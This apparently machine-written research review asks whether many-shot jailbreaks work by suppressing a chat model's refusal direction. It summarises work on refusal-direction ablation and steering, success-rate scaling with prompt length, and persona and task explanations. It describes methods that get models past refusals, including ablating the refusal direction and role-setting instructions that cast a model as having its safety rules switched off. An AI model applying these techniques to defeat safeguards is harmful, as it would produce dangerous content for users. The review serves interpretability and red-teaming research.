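# Do Long Prompts of Harmful Examples Work by Suppressing a Model's Refusal Direction?

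## Harmful demonstrations, the refusal direction and three explanations

A many-shot jailbreak is a prompt that gets a chat model to answer a harmful request by placing a long series of invented exchanges before the request. In each exchange, called a demonstration or "shot", a user asks for something harmful and an assistant complies. The model may reliably refuse the same request on its own, and the attacker doesn't change the model's weights, so the text before the request must explain the change in behavior.

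How harmful demonstrations get a model to comply with harmful requests is an open question. In many chat models, researchers have found a single direction in the internal activations that controls refusal. Removing it mostly stops the model from refusing, while adding it makes the model refuse even harmless requests. One obvious explanation is that harmful demonstrations work mainly by weakening this direction. Two other serious explanations are that they teach the model a task or that they change the character it plays.

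### The attack and in-context learning

The attack became practical when context windows, the amount of text a model can take in at once, grew from about 4,000 tokens (words or fragments of words) in early 2023 to a million or more in some models a year later. In 2024 Anil, Durmus and colleagues, in *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, tried it with up to 256 demonstrations. On Claude 2.0, an Anthropic model from 2023, five demonstrations achieved nothing on requests for violent or deceitful content, and 256 worked consistently. If q stands for a request and a for an assistant's answer, a prompt with n demonstrations has this shape:

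(q₁, a₁), (q₂, a₂), … , (qₙ, aₙ), q*

The model has to supply the answer to q*, the target request. The same format works with harmless material. If the prompt contains word pairs such as hot–cold and tall–short and ends with "early", a capable model will answer "late" without being told to give opposites. This is in-context learning, a change in a model's behaviour caused by examples in the prompt, with no change to its weights. Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024), a plain-language summary of the research, treats the attack as a special case of in-context learning, partly because its success grows with the number of demonstrations along the same kind of power law as performance on harmless tasks.

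That classification is probably right, but it doesn't explain what the examples change inside the model. "In-context learning" refers to an effect of examples on behaviour, so it would cover both a drop in some refusal signal and a newly acquired task.

### The residual stream

Chat models are transformers, a type of neural network that keeps one running vector for each token position in the text. Every layer reads this vector, computes something from it and adds the result back in. The running vector is the residual stream. Within a layer, two components make their additions in turn. Writing x for the vector at position i:

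x̃ᵢ = xᵢ + Attention(x₁, … , xᵢ)

next xᵢ = x̃ᵢ + MLP(x̃ᵢ)

Attention is the only component that moves information from earlier positions to later ones, since the MLP (multilayer perceptron) takes input only from its own position. The demonstrations can therefore affect the answer only through what attention adds to the residual stream at the target request and after it.

Chat models also use a template that places a few formatting tokens between each request and its answer. At those tokens, the model has processed the whole request but has not started answering, so they are a sensible place to look for signs that it will refuse.

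### Extracting the direction

The idea that one direction controls refusal comes from Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They began with 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and ran each through the model. At every layer, and at every template position after the instruction, they computed the mean activation over the harmful set and the mean over the harmless set, then subtracted:

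d = mean(harmful) − mean(harmless)

This gives one candidate vector per layer and position. To choose among them, Arditi and colleagues used 32 more instructions of each kind and a quick measure of refusal. They added up the probabilities of the tokens that typically open a refusal and converted the total to log-odds (the logarithm of the ratio of a probability to its complement). Of the candidates that passed three checks, they chose the one whose removal lowered this measure most on harmful instructions. Adding the candidate had to make refusal of harmless instructions more likely than not by this measure, and removing it had to leave the model's next-token predictions on harmless instructions almost unchanged. The candidate also had to come from the first 80% of the layers, because a direction taken near the output might simply block a word like "I", with which many refusals begin. For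 the 8-billion-parameter Llama-3, the chosen vector came from layer 12 of 32.

The selection step matters more than the subtraction because many directions separate harmful from harmless text, and most of them may not affect whether the model refuses. In the strict sense, a direction is a refusal direction only if it has passed a causal test.

Three operations use it. Let r be d scaled to length one.

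- Projection: r·x, a single number for how much of the activation lies along the direction.
- Ablation: x′ = x − (r·x)r, which removes that component and leaves the rest.
- Addition, or steering: x′ = x + kr, where k sets the strength. Arditi and colleagues added d itself, so their k was the original distance between the two means.

If x = (3, 4) and r = (1, 0), the projection is 3, ablation gives (0, 4), and steering with k = 2 gives (5, 4). The experiments ablated the direction at every layer and position, but added it only at the layer it came from, also at every position.

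These formulas were still standard in late 2026. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) uses the same removal and steering steps but computes the direction from different prompts. It subtracts the mean over prompts the model did not refuse from the mean over prompts it refused, whereas the original method contrasts harmful with harmless prompts. It also reports cosine similarity, which is the projection divided by the length of the activation. Cosine similarity and projection can disagree if a prompt changes that length, as a very long prompt might.

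### What the original experiments found

Arditi and colleagues tested 13 open chat models from five families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. The unmodified models refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a public test set. Ablating the refusal direction cut refusals sharply and produced unsafe answers. In Llama-3 8B, the share of answers with a stock refusal phrase fell from 95% to 1%, and the share that a separate safety classifier judged safe fell from 97% to 15%. Adding it increased refusals on 100 harmless instructions. For example, Gemma 7B declined to list the physical benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga can be dangerous.

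Ablation had few other detectable effects. Scores on most general benchmarks changed by about a point or less, but accuracy on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, fell in every model. Preliminary checks on Llama-3 8B suggested that the model's chat personality stayed the same.

Arditi and colleagues also built the ablation into the weights, so that no component could write along the refusal direction, and measured attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer. For Llama-2 7B, the rate was 79.9% with no system prompt (the standing instructions that a developer places before a conversation) and 22.6% with the model's default system prompt, which contains safety guidelines. For Llama-2 70B, the figures were 62.9% and 4.4%. The Qwen models showed no such gap. So in the Llama-2 family, the system prompt changed how often the models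 gave harmful answers even when the refusal direction was unavailable, and it must have done so by some other route. If safety guidelines can reduce harmful answers this way, harmful demonstrations might also increase them without acting on the refusal direction, at least in some models.

It's also unclear what the direction represents. Models refuse most harmful instructions, so the subtraction alone can't separate a representation of harm from a representation of refusal. Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that their direction could stand for harm or danger. This reading is more plausible because they also found that the direction responds to harmful text in base models, which have had no chat training and don't refuse. Later researchers therefore look for a separate harmfulness direction, which tracks whether the model represents a request as harmful, regardless of whether it refuses. There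 may also be more than one refusal direction. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) reports distinct directions for 11 categories of refusal.

Arditi and colleagues' 2024 work came closest to explaining a jailbreak when it examined an adversarial suffix, a string of apparent gibberish that an optimiser finds and an attacker appends to a request. They ran 128 harmful instructions through Qwen 1.8B alone, with the adversarial suffix, and with a random suffix of the same length. Cosine similarity with the refusal direction was high for the instructions alone and with random suffixes, but dropped to roughly the level of harmless instructions with the adversarial suffix. The adversarial suffix also caused the eight attention heads that wrote most strongly to the refusal direction to shift their attention from the harmful instruction to the suffix.

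Demonstrations would need to show this same pattern if they work by suppressing the refusal direction, and the experiment included a control for length. But the result covers only one suffix in one small model, and Arditi and colleagues did not test many-shot prompts, which are pages of fluent dialogue and not much like a 20-token string of gibberish.

Results from other jailbreaks are also too mixed to support a quick generalisation. *HARC* (2026) finds that DAN, a family of hand-written role-play prompts, lowers the refusal signal while the model reads the prompt but leaves the harmfulness signal intact. PAIR, an attack that rewrites the request automatically, lowers the harmfulness signal while the refusal signal stays active. *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (2024) compared several attacks and found that those which most reduced the models' representation of harm did not succeed most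 often. Suppressing these signals is therefore one way for a jailbreak to work, and each kind of attack needs to be measured separately.

### Three accounts of the demonstrations

On the refusal-suppression account, harmful demonstrations work mainly by lowering the refusal projection at the target request, without changing the model's knowledge or willingness to help. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found some evidence for this in *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*. As the number of demonstrations rose from one to 16, the activations for a fixed harmful request drifted from the harmful side to the harmless side. However, the axes they used were the main directions of variation in a set of harmful and harmless prompts, and these had not passed the causal test that defines a refusal direction.

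On the task account, the demonstrations teach or cue the task of answering harmful requests, much as the pairs hot–cold and tall–short cue the task of giving opposites. The best support for the general mechanism comes from Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*. They identified a small set of attention heads whose output mattered causally for in-context learning, averaged each head's output over many prompts that demonstrate one task, and summed the averages to get a function vector. Adding this vector to the residual stream on a prompt with no examples triggers the task. In GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, this raised accuracy over six simple tasks, such as antonyms and translation, from 5.5% to 57.5%. The experiments didn't test whether complying with harmful requests is a task of this sort.

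*Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning* (2026) explains that a related quantity, the task vector, comes directly from the residual stream instead of from chosen heads. A task vector for "answer these requests" could therefore well contain a negative component along the refusal direction.

The persona account holds that the demonstrations make the model play a different character, one that complies with everything or is actively malicious. A persona vector is a direction in the model's activations that tracks a character trait. Zhong and Li (2026), in *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, extracted one for compliance and steered with it. In Llama-3.1 8B, refusals fell from 97.4% to 1.6%, although more than half of the outputs were incoherent and only 42% were real compliance. The compliance vector was close to perpendicular to the refusal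 direction (cosine −0.18), so it was not just the refusal direction reversed. Adding the refusal direction back at an early layer left refusals at 2.6%, while adding it at two late layers raised them to 65.5%. Zhong and Li conclude that the persona stops the model from expressing a refusal it has already computed.

Their headline result is that removing the compliance vector at layer 20 restored refusals to 96.8%. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because they had injected the vector at the same layer and removing it there mostly cancels the injection. Removing it two layers later is a better test, and that still restored refusals to 85.9%, compared with 1.6% for a random direction. They used steering rather than demonstrations to induce the persona in every case.

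The accounts lead to different expectations:

| Account | (a) Refusal projection as demonstrations are added | (b) Behaviour after ablating or restoring the direction | (c) Spillover to unrelated behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal suppression | Falls, in step with rising compliance | Ablation without demonstrations does about as much as a long prompt, and demonstrations add little to it. Restoring the lost projection restores refusal | Little |
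| Task | May stay high; any fall is a by-product | Demonstrations keep raising compliance after ablation. Restoring the lost projection leaves much of the compliance in place | Only where a question resembles the demonstrated task |
| Persona | May stay high in the layers that compute refusal | Restoring the direction early fails, and restoring it late works in part. Removing the persona vector brings refusal back | Broad: harmless questions also get answers in character |

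The prediction under (b) is harder to test because ablation alone takes many models close to full compliance, which leaves little room for demonstrations to increase it. A fair test needs either a measure that can still register an increase near full compliance, such as log-odds, or a model that still refuses harmful requests after ablation, as Llama-2 does with its system prompt.

Prediction (c) looks like the clearest way to distinguish the persona account from the others, and the effect it describes can occur. In *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave a Gemini model eight pieces of harmful advice, either as an assistant's past answers or as documents to consult. Presenting the advice as past answers raised the rate of misaligned answers to a broad set of other questions by 30 to 32 percentage points, though several other models showed no gap between the formats.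 Such spillover would be evidence for a malicious persona, but a merely compliant persona might answer harmless questions exactly as the ordinary assistant does. The persona account would then be hard to distinguish from the task account by behaviour alone, and telling them apart would require examining the activations.

### What "mainly" would mean

More than one of these accounts could be true. The demonstrations might cue a task, and the task representation might then lower the refusal projection. In that case, the task account describes what the model picks up from the examples, and the suppression account describes how it takes effect. Or the demonstrations might act along several routes at once. Saying that they work "mainly" by one route is therefore a claim about its share of the total effect, which requires a scale on which the influences add.

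Log-odds are a reasonable candidate. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, combined demonstrations and steering in one experiment and fitted this formula:

log-odds of the behaviour = a·m + b + γN^(1−α)

Here m is the steering strength, N is the number of demonstrations, b is the model's starting inclination, and a, γ and α are fitted constants. Steering shifts the log-odds by a fixed amount, and demonstrations add an amount that grows more slowly than their number. The experiment tested whether the model would agree, in yes-or-no answers, with statements typical of a persona, such as a psychopathic or narcissistic one. On held-out data from Llama-3.1 8B, the formula's predictions correlated with the model's probabilities at 0.98. Because the experiment used persona vectors and short answers, it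 remains an assumption that the two effects add together as predictably for refusal of open-ended harmful requests.

If it does, prediction (b) becomes harder to interpret. Adding enough of the refusal direction would offset the demonstrations even if they had never changed the model's projection onto it, because the two influences sum. Steering a jailbroken model back to refusal therefore shows that the direction can outweigh the demonstrations, but not that the demonstrations worked by lowering the projection. Showing that requires restoring only what was lost, by holding the projection at the value it had with no demonstrations.

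That suggests a definition. Let L(n) be the log-odds of compliance after n demonstrations, and let L′(n) be the same quantity with the projection held at its zero-demonstration value. Then:

share through the refusal direction = [L(n) − L′(n)] / [L(n) − L(0)]

Suppose that demonstrations raise the log-odds of compliance from −4 to +2, a shift of 6. If the log-odds reach only −2 when the projection is held fixed, the direction accounts for 4 of the 6 units, and "mainly" is fair. If they still reach +1, it accounts for only 1 of the 6. Measuring the shift in probabilities would distort these shares. A rise from −4 to −2 increases the probability of compliance from about 2% to 12%, while an equal rise from −2 to 0 increases it from 12% to 50%, so whichever influence acts near the midpoint seems to account for most of the effect. The direction's share may also vary between models and with the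 number of demonstrations, n. It could account for most of the effect at eight demonstrations but much less at 256.

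## Behavioural experiments on long prompts

L(n), the log-odds of compliance after n demonstrations, is one of the quantities used to calculate that share, and it can be measured without access to activations. Several groups have measured how compliance changes with n, and their results differ. In some experiments compliance rises steadily, while in others it falls sharply after a handful of demonstrations and recovers only when the prompt fills the context window.

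### The power law of 2024

Anil and colleagues ran the attack on five models: Claude 2.0, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B. They looked for harmful answers to requests about topics such as weapons and disinformation, yes-or-no agreement with statements typical of a malign personality, and insults in reply to harmless questions. On Claude 2.0, the share of harmful answers was still rising when prompts reached nearly 70,000 tokens. It was 61% on requests involving deception with 205 demonstrations. In the personality test, which covered all five models, about 128 demonstrations were enough to produce agreement with the malign statements.

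A success rate barely moves while a model still refuses nearly every time, so they also tracked the negative log-likelihood of harmful answers. This is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to a harmful answer written in advance, and lower values mean a stronger attack. Averaged over many requests, it followed a power law:

−E[log P(harmful answer | n demonstrations)] = C·n^(−α) + K

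Here E stands for the average, C sets the height of the curve, α sets how fast it falls, and K is its floor. When K is zero, the law is a straight line on a log-log plot, where C determines the intercept and α the slope.

Ordinary safety training, whether by supervised or reinforcement learning, raised C but left α roughly unchanged. Training against the attack itself, using prompts with up to ten demonstrations, had the same effect. With K at zero, bringing the measure down to a level t takes n = (C/t)^(1/α) demonstrations. If α were 0.25, doubling C would multiply the required number by 16. This makes the attack much harder when the context window is short, but a long enough prompt always succeeds.

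The parallel with in-context learning on harmless tasks is based on six datasets of trivia, logic and common-sense questions, where the same measure also followed a power law. If harmful demonstrations worked differently, for example by wearing down a safety mechanism, there would be no obvious reason for their effect to grow as ordinary learning from examples does. The shared power law is therefore some evidence of a shared process, and Anil and colleagues present it only as such.

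The shape of the curve doesn't identify a mechanism, though, because Anil and colleagues derived power laws from two different mechanisms in a simplified model of attention. An average over many requests can also have a shape that no single request has. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) gives an example from another attack, which samples many answers to the same harmful request. The success of that attack did not follow a fixed power law, and a bend in the curve that earlier work had reported could be an artefact of finite test sets, determined by their hardest prompts.

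There is also a problem with the measure. The negative log-likelihood of a written-out answer has two parts:

−log P(answer) = −log P(model complies) − log P(this wording | model complies)

Demonstrations can reduce the second part by showing the style and length of the answers to come. The first part is usually small. For a model that refuses 9,999 times in 10,000, it is only about 9, while the total for deception requests was above 500. For long answers, the curve therefore probably reflects wording more than willingness. This weakens the finding that safety training leaves the slope unchanged, since the unchanged slope may only mean that the model still picks up a style as quickly as before. The objection mostly does not apply to yes-or-no answers or to the sampled success rates, which also rose.

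### Prompt length and harmless filler

When Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) added harmful demonstrations to prompts for Llama-3.1 8B in *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, the negative log-likelihood fell steadily, but the success rate stayed close to zero over most of the range. They used the success rate for the rest of the study. They tested chat models from the Llama and Qwen families on 50 requests that the models refused when asked plainly, with prompts of up to 128,000 tokens, the longest these models support. They ran each experiment with five random orderings of the demonstrations and used GPT-4o as the judge.

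When the prompt began with a neutral instruction, harmful demonstrations had almost no effect until the context window was nearly full. At 256 demonstrations, the success rate was 10% on Qwen2.5 7B and 4% on Llama-3.1 70B. At 512, which took the prompt to 128,000 tokens, the rate jumped to 92% and 78%. Llama-3.1 8B never rose above 2%. Model size had no consistent effect. Anil and colleagues had found that larger models in the Claude 2.0 family learned faster from demonstrations, but here the 72B Qwen model reached only 4%, compared with 92% for the 7B model.

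To separate the effect of prompt length from that of the number of demonstrations, Kim and colleagues built sets of harmful demonstrations that averaged roughly 1,000, 250 and 64 tokens each. At 128,000 tokens, the prompts contained 128, 512 and 2,048 demonstrations, and success rates on Llama-3.1 70B were close, at 88%, 85% and 80%. The researchers conclude that length matters more than number. This holds for the longest prompts but not for mid-length ones. At about 8,000 tokens, the same three sets gave success rates of 6%, 2% and 68%. The number alone does not predict success either, since 128 demonstrations from each set gave 88%, 4% and 68%.

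These runs, like most of the study, opened with a different instruction, which cast the model as an unrestricted system with its safety rules switched off. Under the same instruction, Kim and colleagues replaced the harmful demonstrations with other material. The success rates on Llama-3.1 70B were:

| Text before the request | About 2,000 tokens | About 128,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Varied harmful demonstrations | 4% | 85% |
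| Varied harmless questions and answers | 90% | 33% |
| Half harmful, half harmless | 29% | 68% |
| A harmful demonstration, repeated | 19% | 79% |
| A harmless question and answer, repeated | 52% | 85% |
| Meaningless questions and answers | 61% | 76% |
| Meaningless prose | 47% | 95% |
| Ordinary essays | 21% | 15% |

Kim and colleagues infer from results like these that the harmfulness of the examples hardly matters, and they describe harmless examples as consistently more effective on Llama models. Their figures for the 70-billion-parameter model don't fully support this. Harmless examples did far better on short prompts, but at full length they reached only 33%, against 85% for harmful ones. The essays peaked at 91% on prompts of about 8,000 tokens and then declined. Content clearly made a difference, but how harmful it was does little to explain the ranking.

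The role-setting instruction makes these results harder to interpret. On its own, it got harmful answers from Llama-3.1 70B on only 3% of requests, and adding one harmless example raised that to 83%. The example may simply have prompted the model to act on the instruction. Kim and colleagues varied the instruction only for the harmful demonstrations, so their data don't show whether harmless text would work on a model with no instruction to drop its rules. Because the instruction also assigns the model a persona, most of the study measures how long prompts interact with that persona, not the effect of demonstrations alone.

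Harmful demonstrations often brought refusal back. Under a third instruction, an explicit jailbreak, Qwen2.5 7B complied with 97% of requests with no demonstrations, none with 64, and 97% again with 512. Distance may explain part of the dip, because each added example pushes the instruction further from the request. But it can't explain all of it. On Llama-3.1 70B with the role-setting instruction, success fell to 4% after only eight harmful demonstrations, while 64 harmless or meaningless ones of similar length left it at 33% and 14%, respectively. The harmful content probably also served as a warning sign. This would not be surprising, since Llama 3.1's developers reported training it against many-shot jailbreaks.

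The base version of Llama-3.1 8B fits this reading. It gave harmful answers more often after harmful demonstrations than after harmless ones, as expected of a model that continues the pattern in its prompt. The chat version gave harmful answers more often after the harmless demonstrations. So chat training seems to have made the model resist the pattern that the attack relies on, while leaving it more exposed to other kinds of long prompts.

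### Demonstrations as evidence

A more orderly picture comes from models that accept images as well as text. Zhang, Mistry and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting*, tested seven of them with up to 12 harmful demonstrations. In the text version of the attack, success rose at every step:

| Model | 0 demonstrations | 4 | 8 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
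| Qwen3-VL-8B | 21.5% | 43.5% | 53.1% | 61.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 10.8% | 29.2% | 35.7% | 46.9% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 19.3% | 37.6% | 40.1% | 50.5% |

The mix of demonstrations also mattered. With the total fixed at eight, increasing the number of harmful demonstrations from two to eight raised the success rate on GPT-5.4 from 12.2% to 35.7%. Success rose from 26.2% to 41.9% when the eight demonstrations covered eight categories of harm instead of one.

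Zhang and colleagues explain these trends by treating the model as if it had two modes of behaviour, one safe and one harmful. The harmful mode starts with a small probability λ, which safety training has pushed down. The model then updates on each demonstration as a statistician would update on evidence:

log-odds of the harmful mode = log[λ/(1 − λ)] + Σᵢ log[P(dᵢ | harmful mode) / P(dᵢ | safe mode)]

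Each term in the sum measures how much better the harmful mode predicts demonstration dᵢ, given the ones before it. A harmful question with a compliant answer adds to the total, and one with a refusal subtracts from it. Suppose λ is 1%, so the log-odds start at −4.6, and each harmful demonstration adds 0.5. Ten demonstrations then raise the log-odds to +0.4 and the probability of the harmful mode to 60%. Safety training that lowers λ would only increase the number of demonstrations needed, much as a higher intercept does in the 2024 power law.

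A logistic formula of this general kind, fitted to some of the measurements, predicted success on the others with a typical error of 3.5 percentage points. The simplest version, in which every demonstration adds the same amount, fits less well. In log-odds, the GPT-5.4 results rise from −2.1 to −0.9, then −0.6, then −0.1, so the first four demonstrations add more than the next eight combined. Redundancy between similar demonstrations, which Zhang and colleagues allow for, could explain this. Bigelow and colleagues' formula for demonstrations and steering also has diminishing returns.

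Adding benign demonstrations did little to offset the harmful ones. GPT-5.4 gave harmful answers to 29.2% of requests after four harmful demonstrations and to 28.6% after four harmful and four benign ones. On Qwen3-VL-8B, the rate fell from 43.5% to 38.5%.

Two features of the design limit what these figures show about demonstrations alone. The researchers altered the target requests with the same adversarial procedure as the demonstrations, so the column for zero demonstrations already includes an attack. They also report that success rises with the "strength" of the demonstrations, meaning the size of the adversarial alteration. If the target requests were also altered more as strength increased, that could explain much of the trend.

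The direct evidence for two modes is weak. Zhang and colleagues collected hidden states from Qwen3-VL-8B's responses under different sets of demonstrations, and found that two clusters described them better than one, three or four. But refusals and compliant answers are different texts, so their hidden states would probably form separate clusters whatever had caused the model to comply. The formula would also be the same whether "harmful mode" meant a lowered refusal projection, an inferred task or an adopted character, so it doesn't distinguish between the three accounts.

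### Why the results disagree

The results conflict most sharply on Llama-3.1 8B. Kim and colleagues found that harmful demonstrations almost never worked on this model under the neutral instruction, and that success with their main set peaked at 10% under the role-setting one. *PANDAS* (Ma, Pan and Farahmand, 2025), a paper on strengthening the attack, reports baseline runs of the ordinary version on the same model. On the 520 requests of AdvBench, a public test set, success rose from 0.6% with no demonstrations to 16% with 16 and 45% with 64, then fell slightly to 42% with 128.

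The method of counting successes explains part of the gap. Ma and colleagues tried each request three times, with fresh demonstrations each time, and counted a success if any try worked. But a 45% success rate over three tries requires an average of at least 15% per try, so the counting method can't fully explain a difference between 45% and almost zero. The choice of requests probably can't either, since Llama-3.1 8B refused nearly all of AdvBench without demonstrations.

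The source of the demonstrations is a better candidate. Anil and colleagues and Ma and colleagues had models without safety training write theirs, whereas Kim and colleagues took theirs mainly from public datasets of harmful questions and answers. Kim and colleagues wonder whether the attack depends on material that the target model hasn't seen. If the developers trained their models on the same public datasets or similar ones, the models would easily recognise the demonstrations as something to refuse. No one has tested this by swapping the demonstrations between the two set-ups.

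Measured success rates also depend on the judge, sometimes enormously. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) reported a 96.0% success rate for attacks in low-resource languages when they searched for refusal phrases, and 2.7% when a language model judged the answers. *Escaping Alignment* found in a blind human audit that 14% of the answers flagged by one automated judge were really harmful, compared with 79% for another. Ma and colleagues found a smaller gap with Qwen2.5 7B, which often produced harmless text loosely related to the request. With 128 demonstrations, the attack's success rate on AdvBench was 35% by refusal phrases and 11% by a safety classifier. Kim and colleagues' judge was instructed to decide mainly whether the model had accepted or rejected the request, so some of the 92% success rate they report for the same model at full length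 might be rambling rather than real compliance.

Zhang and colleagues stopped at 12 demonstrations, so they could not have seen a collapse at 64 or a rebound at 512. The rebound comes at the limit of what the models can process, where they may be failing more generally. In *PANDAS*, two of the models with smaller context windows produced gibberish beyond 32 or 64 demonstrations.

Length alone can shift refusal in either direction. *When Refusals Fail* (2025) padded the prompts of AI agents and found that one model's refusals rose to nearly 40% at 200,000 tokens, while GPT-5's very high refusal rate did not fall at any length. Harmless filler could lower refusal by diluting the harmful content. *LongGuard* (2026) tested safety classifiers, which are simpler than chat models, on unsafe passages in prompts of up to 32,000 tokens. The share of unsafe content they caught fell from 76% to 25% when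 the filler was harmless, but only from 85% to 68% when it was repeated unsafe text. A prompt packed with harmful demonstrations doesn't dilute the harm, so if prompts filled with harmless text and prompts filled with harmful demonstrations both succeed at 128,000 tokens, the reasons may differ.

All this makes it hard to say how vulnerable recent models are. The figures for GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, around 50% with 12 demonstrations, probably overstate the effect of an ordinary many-shot prompt because the requests were altered, although 12 is a small number of demonstrations. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026), which tested automated jailbreaks in general, found that Claude Opus 4.8 resisted 89% of attempts in the attack family that worked best against it. Opus 4.8 still produced 1,315 answers that at least four of five judges considered harmful, and Claude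 Fable 5 produced 620. These totals don't show how much demonstrations contributed.

### Implications for the three accounts

Rising compliance fits every account, so the power law and the tables above do little to separate them. The odder results are more useful.

The insults are hard to explain by refusal suppression alone. The questions in that test were harmless, so a model had no reason to refuse them, and removing a refusal signal would not make it abusive. Yet demonstrations almost always produced insults when the prompt was long enough, and their effect followed the same kind of power law as the other behaviours. Demonstrations must therefore be able to change what a model says by some route other than refusal. The base model result also supports this, because harmful demonstrations raised its rate of harmful answers although it had little trained refusal to suppress. Neither result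 rules out that demonstrations work mainly by lowering the refusal projection when a chat model faces a harmful request.

Anil and colleagues found that demonstrations drawn only from discrimination failed to elicit deceptive content, while a mixture of every category except deception worked as well as demonstrations of deception. This is hard to explain if the demonstrations cause a general drop in refusal or make the model adopt a character willing to do anything, because either effect should have carried over from discrimination to deception. The results fit better with the model inferring a task, since examples from one narrow topic suggest a narrow task and varied examples suggest a broad one. Kim and colleagues found weaker effects of topic, but at full length on Llama-3.1 70B, demonstrations about discrimination succeeded on 43% of requests, against 78% to 100% for the five other topics.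 The refusal-suppression account could still explain this pattern if models have separate refusal directions for different kinds of harm.

The success of meaningless text is evidence against the task account, because such text demonstrates no harmful task, and against the idea that examples build up a malicious persona. It is consistent with a weakened refusal signal. But all of those runs included the role-setting instruction, which could have supplied both the task and the persona. Repeating them with the neutral instruction would be easy and would remove the ambiguity.

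Behavioural experiments alone cannot show whether long prompts work by suppressing the refusal direction. A harmful answer looks the same whether the refusal projection fell or it stayed high and something later in the network overrode it. Distinguishing these cases, and finding L′(n), requires access to the activations.

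## Activations measured as harmful demonstrations are added

The most direct test of the refusal-suppression account would be to plot the refusal projection at the target request against the number of harmful demonstrations before it. No one appears to have published such a plot for full demonstrations and a causally tested refusal direction, but three studies cover parts of this test. Chen and colleagues varied the number of demonstrations but did not use a refusal direction. Arif, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *One Word at a Time*, plotted a refusal direction against the number of earlier compliant turns in a different attack. *Understanding Jailbreak Success* measured a related direction under a few-shot prompt but did not vary the number of examples.

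### From one to 16 demonstrations

Chen and colleagues put 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 harmful demonstrations before a fixed harmful request to Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They recorded the activations at the prompt's final token, just before the model starts its answer. They used principal component analysis to find the two axes along which activations varied most across a balanced set of harmful and benign prompts without demonstrations, then plotted the many-shot activations on those axes.

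With one demonstration, the activations in both models clustered among those for harmful prompts. With 2, 4 and then 8 demonstrations, the centre of the cluster moved progressively closer to the benign prompts. With 16, the activations formed a separate cluster entirely on the benign side. Such a regular order in two model families is unlikely to be noise, so harmful demonstrations probably shift the model's representation of the prompt consistently.

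These measurements don't show whether the demonstrations move the activations along the refusal direction. Principal component analysis picks the axes along which the points spread out most, regardless of how those axes affect behaviour. If the harmful and benign prompts also differ in topic or phrasing, the axes will reflect those differences too. Chen and colleagues suggest that the axes often line up with the model's internal "safety vector", but they report no cosine similarity between an axis and a refusal direction, and they didn't steer along the axes or ablate them. They could check this with little extra work by extracting a refusal direction for each model and projecting the same activations onto it.

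A prompt can also fall on the benign side of the plot without the model representing it the way it represents benign prompts. The plot shows only two coordinates of Llama-3.1-8B's 4,096-dimensional activations. A prompt with 16 demonstrations is unlike anything in the set used to fit the axes, and its activations could be far from both groups in the other dimensions.

The behavioural results give a further reason for doubt. Chen and colleagues write that the activations at 16 demonstrations have got around the refusal mechanism. But in their test of longer prompts, the attack succeeded on only 22.0% of requests to Qwen2.5-7B at 32 demonstrations and 39.5% at 256. (Their main results give 39.5% for 32 demonstrations, and they don't explain the inconsistency.) On either figure, most requests got no harmful answer, even though the model's activations should already have been on the benign side.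 The simplest explanation is that the axes don't track refusal very closely, though the request in the plot may instead have been unusually easy, or some of the unsuccessful answers may have been harmless without being refusals.

Chen and colleagues also call the drift near-linear and conclude that each demonstration adds a small, consistent displacement. A straight path would not show this, because points on a straight line can be unevenly spaced. The number of demonstrations doubled at each step, so equal displacements per demonstration would make the gaps between successive clusters grow in the ratio 1:2:4:8. Equal gaps would mean that the last eight demonstrations together moved the activations no further than the second one did. Equal gaps would fit the diminishing returns in the behavioural experiments better, but Chen and colleagues report no distances, so the actual spacing is unknown.

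They don't report a layer either, and they don't plot a point for zero demonstrations. They also didn't control for prompt length, which matters because Kim and colleagues got harmful answers with long prompts of meaningless text.

### Demonstrations as fine-tuning steps

To explain the drift, Chen and colleagues argue that harmful demonstrations in a prompt have the same effect as fine-tuning, or further training, on those demonstrations, except that the effect lasts only as long as the prompt. They start with an attacker who can change the weights θ and takes one training step on N demonstrations:

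θ_harm = θ − α(g₁ + g₂ + … + g_N)

Here gᵢ is the gradient of the training loss on demonstration i, and α is the step size. Subtracting the gradients makes the harmful answers more likely. The argument that a prompt has the same effect without changing the weights uses an identity about a single transformer block and an approximation for the activations.

The identity comes from *Learning without training* (2025), a theoretical paper on in-context learning. Let A(x) be the vector that attention passes to the MLP at the last token when the model reads only the request x, and let A(C, x) be the vector it passes when the demonstrations C come first. Let W be the first weight matrix of the MLP. Then:

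W·A(C, x) = (W + ΔW)·A(x), where ΔW = W[A(C, x) − A(x)]A(x)ᵀ / ‖A(x)‖²

The MLP gives the same output with the demonstrations as it would without them if its weights changed by ΔW. For example, if W is 2 and the demonstrations raise the input from 3 to 5, the output rises from 6 to 10. Leaving the input at 3 and increasing the weight by 4/3, to 10/3, would also give 10.

The identity is exact, but it holds for any text in the prompt. A recipe, a list of opposites and a demonstration in which the assistant refuses each have their own ΔW, so the identity can't show that harmful demonstrations push the model towards harmful answers. ΔW also depends on A(x), so each request gets a different weight change, whereas fine-tuning makes one change that applies to every request. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (2025) extends the result from the last token to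 any token, and to blocks with a more realistic structure, but the equivalence still applies to only one block at a time.

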